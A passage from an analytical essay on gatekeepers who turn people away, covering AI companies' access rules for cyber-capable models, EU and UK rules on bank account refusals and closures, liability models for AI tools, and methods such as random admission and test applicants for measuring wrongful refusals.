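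Misuse rates among approved customers would also be useful evidence. If Anthropic found that small firms abused Red Team Access no more often than large ones, the extra proof it asks of small firms would be harder to defend. But a low rate of abuse among small firms could also mean that the extra proof was working, so Anthropic would need to relax a requirement and see whether abuse rose.

Anthropic's tiers and its quick route to reapplying look more like risk management than de-risking. Anthropic also widened access to Mythos from a few dozen partners to individual maintainers in about six months. OpenAI's rule barring individuals from Daybreak Red is more doubtful, because no evidence an individual could send would make them eligible to apply. OpenAI might answer that an organisation can supervise its staff and secure their computers in ways one person cannot, and that GPT-6 Cyber is dangerous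 enough to justify a simple rule.

Commercial interest will lead AI companies to admit some applicants to these programmes faster than others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to increase its sales to businesses. A large bank that wants Daybreak Red could bring in a lot of money, while a volunteer maintainer might bring in almost none and take just as long to check.

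The clearest test may come when an open model can do what GPT-6 Cyber does now. Criminals would no longer need OpenAI's model, so refusing independent researchers would prevent much less harm. But if a researcher it had approved used GPT-6 Cyber to attack a hospital, OpenAI could still face lawsuits and bad publicity, even though an open model would have worked just as well. That risk could give OpenAI a reason to keep refusing independent researchers long after the refusals had stopped protecting anyone else.

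## Laws and liability rules that change whom gatekeepers refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic largely write their own rules about whom to admit, but governments leave banks less freedom. A law can forbid a bank to refuse a customer, make it wait and explain its decision, or let it do cheaper checks. The shopkeeper from the first section, who sends money each month to his mother in a country with an armed insurgency, would fare differently under each kind of law.

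### A right to a basic account

Suppose the shopkeeper lives legally in the European Union and no bank wants him as a customer. *Directive 2014/92/EU* (2014) requires each member state to ensure that enough banks offer a basic payment account to serve every consumer in its territory. With this account he can deposit and withdraw cash, pay by card and make transfers, free or for a reasonable fee. The right to an account extends to asylum seekers, people with no fixed address, and people without a residence permit whom the state cannot expel. A bank has ten business days to accept or refuse a complete application.

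The bank must still refuse if opening the account would break AML law. Once the account is open, the bank can close it only for a few reasons, such as when the customer deliberately used it for illegal purposes, made no transactions for two years, or got it by giving incorrect information. A state can add limited reasons to prevent abuse. The directive does not list losing money on the customer as a reason. Unlike the American order on debanking, it does not require anyone to work out the bank's motive.

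Banks can fairly object that a duty to serve these customers exposes them to risk. On the first section's figures, 100,000 customers like the shopkeeper would cost a bank $5 million a year, and their crimes would do $5 million of harm. But the accounts would be worth $60 million to the customers and their families, so the duty would be worthwhile overall. The bank would probably recover its loss by charging everyone else higher fees. The case for the duty is weaker if criminals learn to claim the same right, because the AML exception lets a bank refuse only the criminals it can identify.

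The right may also give the shopkeeper less than he needs. It guarantees payments within the EU, so he could receive his income and pay his rent but might still be unable to send money to his mother. A state can require banks to add services it considers essential, but the directive does not oblige it to. The right belongs only to consumers, so it would not have helped Dahabshiil, the charities that HSBC dropped, or a bank in Samoa that lost its dollar account.

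### Ninety days' notice in Britain

Britain has made closing an account slower. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) apply to open-ended contracts that customers sign on or after 28 April 2026. A bank that wants to end one must normally give 90 days' notice, explain why in enough detail for the customer to understand, and say how to complain. The exceptions matter a great deal for someone like the shopkeeper:

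| Why the bank closes the account | Minimum notice | Specific reasons required? |
|---|---|---|
| The account loses money | 90 days | Yes |
| He harassed the bank's staff | None, but the bank must tell him without delay | Yes |
| He gave incorrect information, without which the bank would have refused him | None, but the bank must tell him without delay | Yes |
| The bank cannot complete its customer checks | None | No |
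| The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect a link to serious crime | None | No |

Any other law that conflicts with the duty to give notice or reasons takes priority.

If keeping the shopkeeper's account costs the bank $50 a year, giving 90 days' notice costs about $12. Suppose one customer in ten complains and each complaint takes $400 of staff time. Closing the account then costs about $52 on average but saves $50 every year, so the bank will still close any account it would otherwise have kept for much more than a year. The shopkeeper gains three months to find another bank.

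The government expects little more than that. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) lists a better experience for customers during the notice period and a "minor to negligible" boost to economic confidence as the benefits, but not fewer closures. The rules should cost banks and other payment companies £76.1 million over ten years.

An earlier draft would have let a bank skip the notice only if it reasonably believed the customer was involved in serious crime. Financial firms objected that this test was too hard to meet, and the Treasury lowered it to reasonable grounds for suspicion. The change was sensible because the stricter test could have forced a bank to keep serving a suspected launderer for three months. But it removes protection from many of the people who most need it, since customers dropped over AML concerns often look suspicious. It may also tempt a bank to describe an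 unprofitable customer as suspicious.

The rules give some other customers less protection too. If the shopkeeper opened his account before 28 April 2026, the bank can close it with only two months' notice and no explanation, unless it is a basic account. A business that is neither very small nor a charity can also agree to give up the new protections, so a bank could require a large money-transfer company to waive them before accepting it as a customer.

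### A person between the software and the customer

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies to most businesses from July 2027, allows banks to use AI for anti-money-laundering decisions on three conditions. The AI may use only data from the bank's customer checks. A person must meaningfully review any decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, or to change how closely the bank checks them. The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to suspicious activity reports.

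None of this forces a bank to keep a customer it considers dangerous, so the objection about real risk is weaker here. A more serious objection is that employees reviewing a decision may miss mistakes if they see the software's score first, as OCBC's analysts did. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes a checklist from the EU's data-protection supervisor that organisations can use to assess whether human oversight works in practice.

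Thorough review could also make small accounts less attractive, because the rule covers decisions to accept customers as well as decisions to refuse them. An hour of an analyst's time would cost $60, more than the $50 a year that the bank earns on the shopkeeper after paying for its other checks.

The regulation also addresses the risk that one bank's mistake will lead others to refuse the same customer. Banks in an information-sharing partnership can warn each other about higher-risk customers, but each has to make its own assessment before acting on a warning. If the warning contributes to a refusal, the bank must record where it came from. A supervisor could use those records to find people whom several banks had refused because of the same warning. Banks may still give another bank's warning too much weight, particularly if ignoring it would look careless later.

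The EU's AI Act will probably give the shopkeeper little extra protection. The Act puts extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include those used for credit scoring but not those used to detect financial fraud. A money-laundering score is probably not high-risk, because it does not measure whether someone can repay a loan, but it might become so if a bank reused it to decide on loans.

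Even the systems in that category have more time to comply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law postponed the duties for systems that control access to essential services from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge a decision without knowing why a company made it. BEUC successfully campaigned for a right to an explanation in the AI Act, but that right covers only high-risk systems, so the shopkeeper would probably have to rely on the AML regulation instead.

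### Where the explanation stops

Suppose in late 2027 the shopkeeper has an ordinary account with an EU bank whose software flags his monthly transfer to his mother. An employee asks what the money is for. The shopkeeper says it pays for her food and rent, but he has no receipts because she buys food at a market and rents from a cousin.

If the employee suspects a link to terrorism, the bank must report it, however small the sum, and hold the payment until it has filed the report. If the authorities give no instructions within three working days, the bank may assess the risk and release the money. Meanwhile, it must not tell the customer that it has assessed his payment as suspicious or filed a report, so he cannot find out why his mother's rent money is delayed.

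If the bank then closes his account, it can tell him that he failed to show where his money was going. He could challenge that, perhaps with a letter from the cousin. But the European Union's right to an explanation does not apply "in relation to a report". This exception could be read to protect only the report, in which case he can still ask why he lost the account. But it could also be read to cover a closure that followed from the report, and then he may learn nothing.

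Applicants for basic accounts face a similar limit. Irish law requires a bank to give its grounds for refusing one, unless doing so would conflict with the section of the country's anti-money-laundering law that makes it a crime to tip off a suspect (Oireachtas, 2019).

The secrecy is meant to keep a launderer from learning of a report, because he could then move the money and destroy the evidence. He could also infer a report from silence if his bank explained every account closure except those that followed one. A bank might avoid this by sending the same vague letter to every customer whose account it closes, but then honest customers would get no useful explanation.

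A supervisor could help without warning the suspect, because the regulation lets banks disclose reports to supervisors. If the shopkeeper complained, an official could read the file, see that the bank had never asked for a letter from the cousin, and tell the bank to look again. At present, banks have more incentive to report customers than to check whether they are innocent, because a bank may be fined for failing to report a guilty customer but is not liable for reporting an innocent one in good faith.

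### Why banks do more than the law requires

Some rules try to reduce refusals by requiring less of banks. In February 2025 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international AML standards, revised those standards to encourage simpler checks where risk is low. If simpler checks cut the cost of the shopkeeper's account from $250 to $150 a year, the bank would make $50 a year on it instead of losing $50.

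South African banks often passed up a similar opportunity. Regulations let them use simpler identity checks for a basic account aimed at people on low incomes. Researchers interviewed banks' compliance officers in 2011 to find out why banks were not using the simpler checks, then discussed the answers at two workshops. *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (de Koker and Casanovas, 2024) revisits the resulting list of 14 causes of excessive caution.

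Officers were cautious partly because they feared fines for the bank and damage to their own careers, and they were more cautious if they thought the supervisor would not tolerate mistakes. Some also hoped that caution would earn them informal advice and leniency. When a rule was unclear, officers designed checks to satisfy every interpretation that a regulator or court might adopt. This suggests that many banks would choose the broad reading of the EU's secrecy exception.

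Other causes had little to do with punishment, and cutting fines would not have removed them. New enrolment forms required expensive changes to computer systems. Officers expected South African law to change because it did not yet meet existing international standards, and preparing early could spare the bank further costs. Senior managers often wrote one strict rule for everyone because they doubted they could control how branch staff used their discretion. Foreign-owned banks followed their parent companies' standards, and some domestic banks copied British practice. Some officers wanted the additional information because it helped the bank sell other products.

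The interviews show what compliance officers believed, but not how much each cause mattered. They also took place when South African law set out fixed checks, and banks now have to judge risk themselves. De Koker and Casanovas argue that the same causes still apply, and that judging risk gives banks more room to be cautious. For example, assessors sometimes treat the consequences of a $100 crime as equal to those of a $100,000 one. A World Bank study they cite examined 11 national risk assessments from eight large economies and found that only one described its methodology. Banks use national assessments to make their own, so a bank's judgement that a customer is too risky may be based on a poor estimate.

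The Task Force's changes could therefore have little effect unless banks believe their supervisors will accept simpler checks. If a bank spent $100 less on checking the shopkeeper but thought this raised its expected penalty for serving him from $100 to $200, it would still lose $50 a year on him. He might not qualify for simpler checks anyway, because a bank would be unlikely to class transfers to a country with an insurgency as low-risk. The changes should do more for a poor customer who only wants to receive wages and pay local bills.

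De Koker and Casanovas doubt that official encouragement is enough. In 2014 the Task Force asked banks not to drop whole classes of customers, but very large fines continued and mostly cancelled out the message. Supervisors also rarely examined why a bank had refused a client, which suggested to banks that nobody minded. De Koker and Casanovas want supervisors to review those reasons, and they also suggest a legal right to payment services.

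They also want regulators to help protect a bank's reputation when a criminal gets past appropriate checks. This would make it easier for banks to accept the real risk that the other proposals impose on them. But regulators would have to decide which checks were appropriate, and setting the standard too low would protect careless banks. A New Zealand judge identified the underlying problem in a case about a money-transfer company that had lost its account. Parliament wanted banks to keep out criminals and also wanted migrants to be able to send money home, and the judge remarked that "those laudable policy aims conflict".

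### When liability reaches the software developer

The fairness of a bank's decision can also depend on the developer of its software, a company the customer never deals with. A penalty for unfair decisions might make the bank avoid the affected customers, or it might make the developer improve the product. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) studies these responses mathematically, with a doctor in place of the bank.

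A developer first decides how accurate to make an AI tool for each of two groups of patients. Accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, for example because there is less data about its members. A doctor then chooses between two treatments for each patient and can consult the tool first. She is liable if she follows the tool's wrong advice for a patient in the disadvantaged group and the tool is less accurate for that group.

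The doctor consults the tool only when she is unsure, because otherwise its advice would not change her decision. If she gives her own costs the same weight as the patient's health, the share of disadvantaged patients for whom she consults it is

2a − 1 − 2(1 − a)d/b − 2n/b.

Here a is the tool's accuracy for that group, b is the benefit of the right treatment, d is her liability for a wrong answer, and n is the cost of using the tool minus what she earns by using it. A higher d lowers the share, and lowers it more when the tool is often wrong.

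The developer earns a fee f each time she consults the tool, so it loses money when she stops. Its most profitable accuracy for the disadvantaged group is

a = ½ + gf(b + d)/(bk),

where g is the size of that group relative to the other and k measures how expensive accuracy is. This rises with d, because a more accurate tool exposes the doctor to less liability and wins back some of her business.

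The table below applies these formulas to invented figures. The right treatment is worth $100, n is $1, f is $9, and the disadvantaged group is half the size of the advantaged one. The cost measure k is 22.5 for the disadvantaged group and 20 for the advantaged group.

| Liability for a wrong answer | Accuracy, advantaged group | Accuracy, disadvantaged group | Tool used, advantaged group | Tool used, disadvantaged group |
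|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 95% | 70% | 88% | 38% |
| $25, if the developer does nothing | 95% | 70% | 88% | 23% |
| $25, after the developer responds | 95% | 75% | 88% | 35.5% |
| $30 | 82% | 82% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The doctor uses the tool for fewer disadvantaged patients when her liability is $25 than when she has none, although the law exists to protect them. The developer's improvements make up for most of the fall. At about $27, the developer does better by making the tool equally accurate for both groups. That removes the doctor's liability, and she uses the tool much more for disadvantaged patients. But the developer achieves equality partly by making the tool worse for everyone else.

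If the fee is high, the developer responds so strongly that use for the disadvantaged group rises from the start. If it is low, use falls until the developer either equalises accuracy or gives up on the group. Luan and colleagues also find that a law requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off. The advantaged group gets a less accurate tool, and a doctor who earns money from each use may consult it for disadvantaged patients who gain too little to justify the cost.

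The model is theoretical and includes no data on how doctors or developers behave. It assumes the doctor knows exactly how accurate the tool is for each group, and that liability disappears once accuracy is equal. A 2024 US rule prompted the work. It bars health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through such tools, but it does not list equal accuracy as a defence. The rule was still in force in October 2026, although an executive order directs agencies to give lower priority to cases about unintended disparities. If doctors therefore expect little liability, they could be in the range where a small increase in liability makes them use the tool less for the people the rule is meant to protect.

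The parallel with banks is imperfect because a doctor who ignores the tool still treats the patient. Suppose a supervisor fined ING for every customer its software wrongly flagged over a foreign name. ING could check those customers by hand, but if that cost too much, it might find reasons to refuse them. A larger fine could push the software's developer to fix the problem, but only if the developer stood to lose enough business. Until then, ING would be paying for errors it could not correct. Luan and colleagues suggest future research on sharing liability between doctors, hospitals and developers, which would put some of the cost on the company that can improve the tool.

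## Finding out what happens to people who are turned away

To fine banks for wrongful refusals, a supervisor would first have to find out which refusals were wrong. This is difficult because a bank that refuses the shopkeeper never learns how he would have used the account, and seldom learns how he manages without it. Nance and Tsingou (2020) point out in *Who's driving the ship?* that even the definition of de-risking depends on whether the bank would have served the customer if it had not feared regulators, which nobody observes. Complaints don't provide the missing information, because many people never complain. The export study could compare firms only because its researchers had financial accounts both for firms that lost a correspondent and for firms that did not.

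### Outcomes missing from the records

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank, and 20 of them would launder money if they got an account. The bank refuses 200 applicants, including 12 of the launderers:

| Decision | Applicants | Would launder money | Would use the account lawfully | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 800 | 8 | 792 | How each customer behaves, if it catches the launderers |
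| Refused | 200 | 12 | 188 | Nothing |

The bank's records show eight mistakes in 800 cases, an error rate of 1%. But 188 of its 200 refusals were also mistakes. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the data include an outcome (a "label") only for people the gatekeeper admitted. If the bank refused another 200 people, four of them launderers and 196 of them honest, its recorded error rate would fall to 0.67%.

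Fairness checks can go wrong in the same way. One common check asks whether a gatekeeper admits deserving applicants from two groups at the same rate. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a gatekeeper always passes this check if it counts only the people it admitted. The admission rate among those people is 100% for both groups, even if the gatekeeper refused nearly every deserving applicant from one group.

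The problem is worse for money laundering than for lending. A lender knows within months whether a borrower has repaid, but a bank may never discover that a customer is a launderer. Some of the 792 customers the bank believes to be honest may be launderers.

### How one unlucky customer can shut out a country

Missing outcomes do more damage when a bank uses its records to train software. Suppose a bank has had ten customers from a small country, and one was a money mule. The software estimates the risk for that country at 10%, although the true rate is 1%. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 2%, so it accepts nobody else from there. When it retrains the software a year later, it has data on only the same ten customers, so the estimate is still 10%.

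Admitting another 200 customers would probably have corrected the mistake. About two of them would have been mules, bringing the total to three among 210 customers, or 1.4%, which is low enough for the bank to keep admitting people.

A bank that is too trusting gets this correction automatically. If the true rate were 5% and the first ten customers were all honest, the bank would keep admitting people from the country until it had caught enough mules to raise its estimate. A bank that is too suspicious can stay that way indefinitely, because it turns away the customers who could show it was wrong. Such mistakes need not be rare. At a true rate of 1%, ten customers have almost a 10% chance of including at least one mule, so a bank dealing with 100 such countries could expect to shut out nine or ten of them through bad luck alone.

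Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier research that found a gatekeeper has to make some decisions partly at random to avoid making such biases worse. In practice, this means admitting a few people it would normally refuse.

### Lending to rejected applicants at random

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008; published in a finance journal in 2010) describes how a South African lender tried this in 2004. The lender offered small loans to working people on low incomes, mostly for four months at an annual rate of 200%. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict.

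About 3,000 new customers applied at eight branches over two months. Staff approved 1,405 and ruled out 705 for reasons such as suspected fraud or very poor credit histories. The remaining 787 were close to acceptable, but staff would normally have rejected them. Staff were instructed to approve 325 of them, selected at random by a computer, and to reject the other 462. Applicants with better credit scores had a one in two chance of selection and the rest had one in four, which Karlan and Zinman allow for in their analysis.

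Staff had a financial incentive to avoid bad loans, and they lent to only 53% of the people the computer had selected. Karlan and Zinman therefore compare everyone selected with everyone not selected, whether or not they got a loan. If they had looked only at the selected people who got loans, the loans would have seemed more helpful than they were, because staff had chosen the most promising applicants.

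Six to twelve months later, a survey firm that knew nothing about the experiment reached 626 of the 787 households. Selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to be working than those not selected. Their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month, in a sample where 14% had. They were also 7.4 points more likely to be above the poverty line, and their earnings ranked about five percentile points higher. The evidence for these last two effects is weaker, because gaps that large would arise by chance 6% or 7% of the time if selection made no difference. The improvement in food quality was too small to distinguish from chance.

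All the applicants had jobs when they applied, and many people in the survey borrowed to pay for transport, so the loans may have helped them get to work and keep their jobs. But the effect on employment looks almost too large for a typical loan of $127. Only about half of those selected got a loan, so the effect of the loan itself should be about twice the effect of being selected, or 22 points. On a different measure, based on job history, selected applicants were only 2.8 points less likely to have left a job, although the margins of error of the two estimates overlap.

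The loans may also have harmed some borrowers' mental health. Selected applicants scored 8% higher on a stress scale and worse on a combined measure of stress and depression, though neither result was conclusive. Karlan and Zinman found the harm among women but not men. *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials on poverty, instead reports no significant effect on women, and more stress but less depression among men. Because of a software fault, interviewers skipped these questions for almost half the sample, so neither account of the difference between men and women is very reliable.

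The lender earned about $32 on each loan to people it had first rejected. Of the 172 who got loans, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of new borrowers approved in the normal way. By the lender's own standards, most of those 172 rejections had been mistakes. Credit records over the next two years showed no sign that the loans had trapped people in debt.

But the 172 were only 12% of the people the lender rejected during the experiment. Staff picked them from the 325, and the 705 applicants whom staff ruled out had no chance of a loan, so the experiment provides no evidence about how those people would have done with one. The benefits may not carry over to other places, either. When the same researchers ran a similar trial with small businesses in the Philippines, they did not find the increases in profits, business size and household spending that supporters of small loans expect (Karlan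 and Zinman, 2010, *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*).

### When random admission is too dangerous

The South African experiment is fairly easy to defend because the lender did not reject anyone it would otherwise have approved, and a bad loan mainly hurt the lender and the borrower. But the applicants did not know they were in an experiment, and some may have been better off without a loan at 200% interest. A bank that randomly accepted customers it would normally refuse would also put other people at risk, such as fraud victims, who had no say in the decision.

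The law also limits such an experiment to people whom sanctions and AML rules allow the bank to accept. Even then, the bank would want a written assurance that its supervisor would not punish it for crimes these customers commit. The bank could reduce the danger further by capping transfers, as the Minnesota money-transfer shops did, but a cap could also make accounts less useful to honest customers, and the experiment could then understate how much a full account would help them.

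Measuring the rate of a rare crime also requires a large experiment. On the figures in the first section, serving people like the shopkeeper is worthwhile if fewer than about 1 in 770 commit a crime in a year. To be 95% confident of this, a bank would have to admit about 2,300 of them for a year and find no crimes. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the bank has about an 80% chance of finding none. At that rate, the expected harm is about $115,000, and the accounts would be worth $1.4 million to the customers and their families, so the experiment could be justified. But if the bank discovers only one crime in ten, finding none among 2,300 customers would be much weaker evidence that crime is rare.

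Random admission is much harder to defend when one mistake could kill many people. No AI company should choose rejected requests for help with dangerous viruses at random and answer them. It would be safer to ask biologists to read a sample of the refused requests and estimate from their content how many were harmless. The biologists would still know little about who had sent them.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

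A bank may already have some of the evidence it needs if some of its employees are stricter than others. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two employees. The stricter employee admits 800 people, of whom eight turn out to be launderers. The more lenient one admits 900, of whom 11 are launderers. The lenient employee's 100 extra customers include three extra launderers, so the stricter employee probably refused about 97 honest people to keep out three launderers.

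This method assumes that the two sets of applicants were alike to begin with, which random assignment makes likely. It also assumes that the lenient employee would admit everyone the strict one would. If one distrusts charities and the other distrusts restaurants, subtracting one result from the other mixes two different groups of customers. The method also doesn't measure how refusal affected the 100 people whom even the lenient employee refused.

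Comparing reviewers who work at the same time has an advantage over comparing a system before and after a change, because other things may also change between the two periods. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the number of people New Jersey held in jail before trial fell by 67% after it began using software to assess defendants, but they warn that the effects of such software are hard to separate from those of wider reforms to prosecution.

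A gatekeeper can also make some reviewers stricter than others on purpose by changing how it pays them. Cole et al. (2011) had loan officers assess real applications under randomly assigned pay schemes, which produced 14,675 decisions. One scheme rewarded officers for every loan they made, and another rewarded good loans and penalised defaults. Officers paid by volume approved more loans, and the average quality of those loans was lower. A bank could vary pay in this way to learn about borderline customers, although it would admit some people it expected to be riskier.

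Automation can remove this evidence. If the bank uses one model with the same cut-off for every applicant, it has no lenient reviewer to compare the model with. The bank could vary the cut-off slightly at random, which would again admit applicants at random, but only in borderline cases.

### Estimates and the assumptions behind them

If a gatekeeper cannot admit anyone new, it can still calculate the range of possible outcomes. In the table of 1,000 applicants, the bank knows of eight launderers among its customers. It does not know whether none or all of the 200 people it refused would have laundered money, so the total could be anywhere from eight to 208. Stronger assumptions narrow the range:

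| Assumption about the 200 people refused | Number who are honest |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 200 |
| They are at least as risky as the people admitted | 0 to 198 |
| They are also no more than ten times as risky | 180 to 198 |
| They are exactly as risky as the people admitted | 198 |

The true number in this example is 188. The last assumption gives the most precise answer, but that answer is wrong because the bank's checks did pick out some launderers.

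A supervisor may be able to show that a better rule exists even when the outcomes are uncertain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies rules that affect two groups of people. The researchers can sometimes construct a new rule that makes fewer mistakes about both groups, without widening the gap between their admission rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. A supervisor could then ask a bank to change its rule without knowing which past refusals were wrong. So far this is a mathematical result, and they are still working on software and real examples.

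Liu and colleagues also show how to get a single estimate from two stronger assumptions. The first is that people who were refused would have behaved like admitted people with the same recorded characteristics. This fails if an employee noticed something suspicious and did not write it down. The second is that the gatekeeper sometimes admits people of every kind. De-risking often breaks this assumption, so the method is least useful where refusals are broadest. A bank that has dropped every Somali money-transfer company, for example, has no current customers of that kind to learn from.

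Another option is to use a model to predict the missing outcomes, which statisticians call imputation. Valdrighi and colleagues show how its errors can create a false difference between two groups, A and B. In one of their formulas,

apparent gap = true gap + RE − re.

Here the gap is the share of honest people in group B minus the share in group A. R is the share of group B that the bank refuses, and E is the model's error in estimating how many of those refused are honest. Lowercase r and e are the same quantities for group A.

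Suppose 98% of people in each of two groups are honest, and the model underestimates honesty among refused people by 20 percentage points in each group. The bank refuses 10% of group A and 40% of group B. The estimate for group A falls by two points to 96%, and the estimate for group B falls by eight points to 90%. Group B looks six points less honest than group A only because the bank refused more of its members. A bank that believed this result might refuse even more people from group B.

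To limit such errors, Valdrighi and colleagues give extra weight to admitted people who resemble those refused, and encourage the gatekeeper to admit some people it is unsure about. In partly simulated tests, their system was about as fair and accurate as one with access to every outcome. Like the other methods, it works only if the gatekeeper has admitted at least some people of each kind.

### Sending in test applicants

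Researchers can also learn about refusals by applying for the service themselves. In a matched test, two applicants are alike except for one feature, such as a foreign name, so a consistent difference in how a gatekeeper treats them probably comes from that feature. Researchers have long tested employers this way. In the largest such study, researchers sent 83,000 invented job applications to 108 big American companies, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7% of the jobs.

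Test applicants help with selective labels because the researcher knows they are honest. If a bank refuses 30 of 100 honest testers, the researcher can count 30 wrongful refusals without waiting for an outcome. But the result applies only to people like the testers, and it does not show how a real applicant would cope without an account. Testing new applicants also misses existing customers whose accounts the bank closes.

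Banks are harder to test than employers because they check identities, so an invented applicant should fail. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) instead set up a dozen real companies in different parts of the world and used them to approach banks. They found that banks responded only slightly to signs of risk linked to a company's country, and that the prospect of more revenue had little effect on their responses. The small effect of country risk is some evidence against the idea that banks automatically reject companies from certain countries. But an inquiry is only the start of an application, and a bank that replies politely may still refuse later.

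Mystery shopping is a simpler method, in which testers pose as ordinary customers and record what happens. Euronews (2024) reported that homeless people in the European Union still struggled to get a basic bank account, despite having a right to one, because they had no proof of address. Finance Watch (2024), which campaigns on financial regulation, said hard data on such problems had been lacking and sent mystery shoppers to banks in Spain, Germany and Romania. Some banks asked for a work contract, which an unemployed person cannot provide. A bank that does this could turn people away without recording a refusal, because they would give up before applying.

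Supervisors can use mystery shoppers too. EBA's *Report on its mystery shopping exercise into personal loans and payment accounts* (2023) found that 63% of the firms visited in person failed to give shoppers the standard document on account fees, though the exercise did not cover refusals. The agency, which coordinates EU bank supervision, concluded that its other tools might not easily uncover such details or might cost more. In Britain, FCA's *Basic Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that mystery shoppers found banks gave too little support to people who might need a basic account. The banks promised to remove obstacles. Neither exercise used matched pairs, so they are better at finding obstacles than at proving discrimination.

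### When every gatekeeper refuses the same person

All these methods measure one gatekeeper's mistakes, so they can miss systemic rejection. If three banks each refuse 20% of applicants, all three will refuse 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their decisions are unrelated, but 20% if they use identical software and data. A supervisor looking at the banks separately would not notice the difference, because each bank refuses 20% in both cases.

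Bommasani and colleagues measured systemic rejection in hiring using records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 3.4 million people, who submitted 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from late 2018 to 2022. For each type of job, pymetrics had at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the games, then trained a model to identify applicants who played similarly. The models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for employers to read. They did not see whom the employers hired.

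They grouped people by the number of positions they had applied for, and counted the share in each group whom the models never recommended. They then calculated what that share would be if the decisions were independent. For someone who applied to k positions, the chance of rejection from all of them would be

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ),

where each s is the share of applicants that the model for that position recommends. This is like replacing one person who applied to three jobs with three strangers who applied to one each.

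Actual systemic rejection was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got no recommendation, compared with well under 0.1% on the same rough calculation. That 4% is the study's best-known result, but it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The 10% figure is more reliable because it represents about 3,600 people.

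Shared models can't explain most of the extra rejections. Employers shared 42 of the models, but very few applicants in the data were assessed by the same model at different employers. One explanation is that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications, so different models assessed the same performance. The study also counts positions rather than employers, so some of the rejections may come from people who applied for several jobs at one company.

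Some applicants may have been weaker candidates for most of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they cannot rule this out. For comparison, they reanalysed the 83,000 invented applications and found that rejections closely matched the independent baseline. They suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be a feature of screening by a single vendor. But researchers had designed the invented applications to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ways that many employers care about. So some real applicants would probably have been rejected more often than the baseline predicts, even if every employer had used its own staff to screen them.

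The rejected applicants might have succeeded if they had applied more widely. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen people through 495 models, and every person got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also limited each person to models for jobs that similar applicants had tried. A person then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

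Employers and banks refuse people for different reasons. An employer with one vacancy has to reject nearly everyone, including good candidates, while a bank can usually accept every customer it considers safe and profitable. Employers also worry much less about being punished for an applicant's crimes. The study is therefore evidence about how often gatekeepers refuse the same person, but not about why banks refuse people or how many of their refusals are wrong. To measure systemic rejection among banks, a supervisor would need records that follow each applicant from one bank to the next. Those records would have to be kept from the banks, because otherwise one bank's refusal could become a reason for others to refuse.

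## An evaluation that counts harm to people turned away

Methods for recovering missing outcomes can estimate how many honest people a gatekeeper refuses, but someone still has to decide whether those refusals were worth it. That depends on how bad each mistake is and on where people go after a refusal.

### Choosing between two gates

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a service, and 100 of them intend to misuse it. The gatekeeper can use either of two sets of checks, gate A or gate B:

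| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers admitted | 5 | 8 |
| Misusers refused | 95 | 92 |
| Legitimate people admitted | 95,900 | 98,900 |
| Legitimate people refused | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Let w be the average cost of a wrongful refusal to the person refused and their dependants, and let X be the average harm a misuser does once admitted. If the gates cost the same to run, gate A does less harm in total when

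5X + 4,000w < 8X + 1,000w.

This simplifies to 3,000w < 3X, or X > 1,000w. Gate A stops three more misusers but wrongly refuses 3,000 more people, so it is better only if stopping one misuser prevents more harm than 1,000 wrongful refusals cause.

Suppose 60% of the legitimate people who are refused find an equal service elsewhere and lose nothing. Gate A then leaves 1,600 people worse off and gate B leaves 400, a difference of 1,200. Gate A is better when 1,200w < 3X, which simplifies to X > 400w.

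Displacement pushes the threshold back up. If half the refused misusers do the same harm elsewhere, the 95 refused by gate A still cause 47.5X of harm and the 92 refused by gate B cause 46X. With the misusers each gate admits, the totals are 52.5X for gate A and 54X for gate B. Gate A now prevents only 1.5X more misuse harm than gate B, so it is better when 1,200w < 1.5X, or X > 800w.

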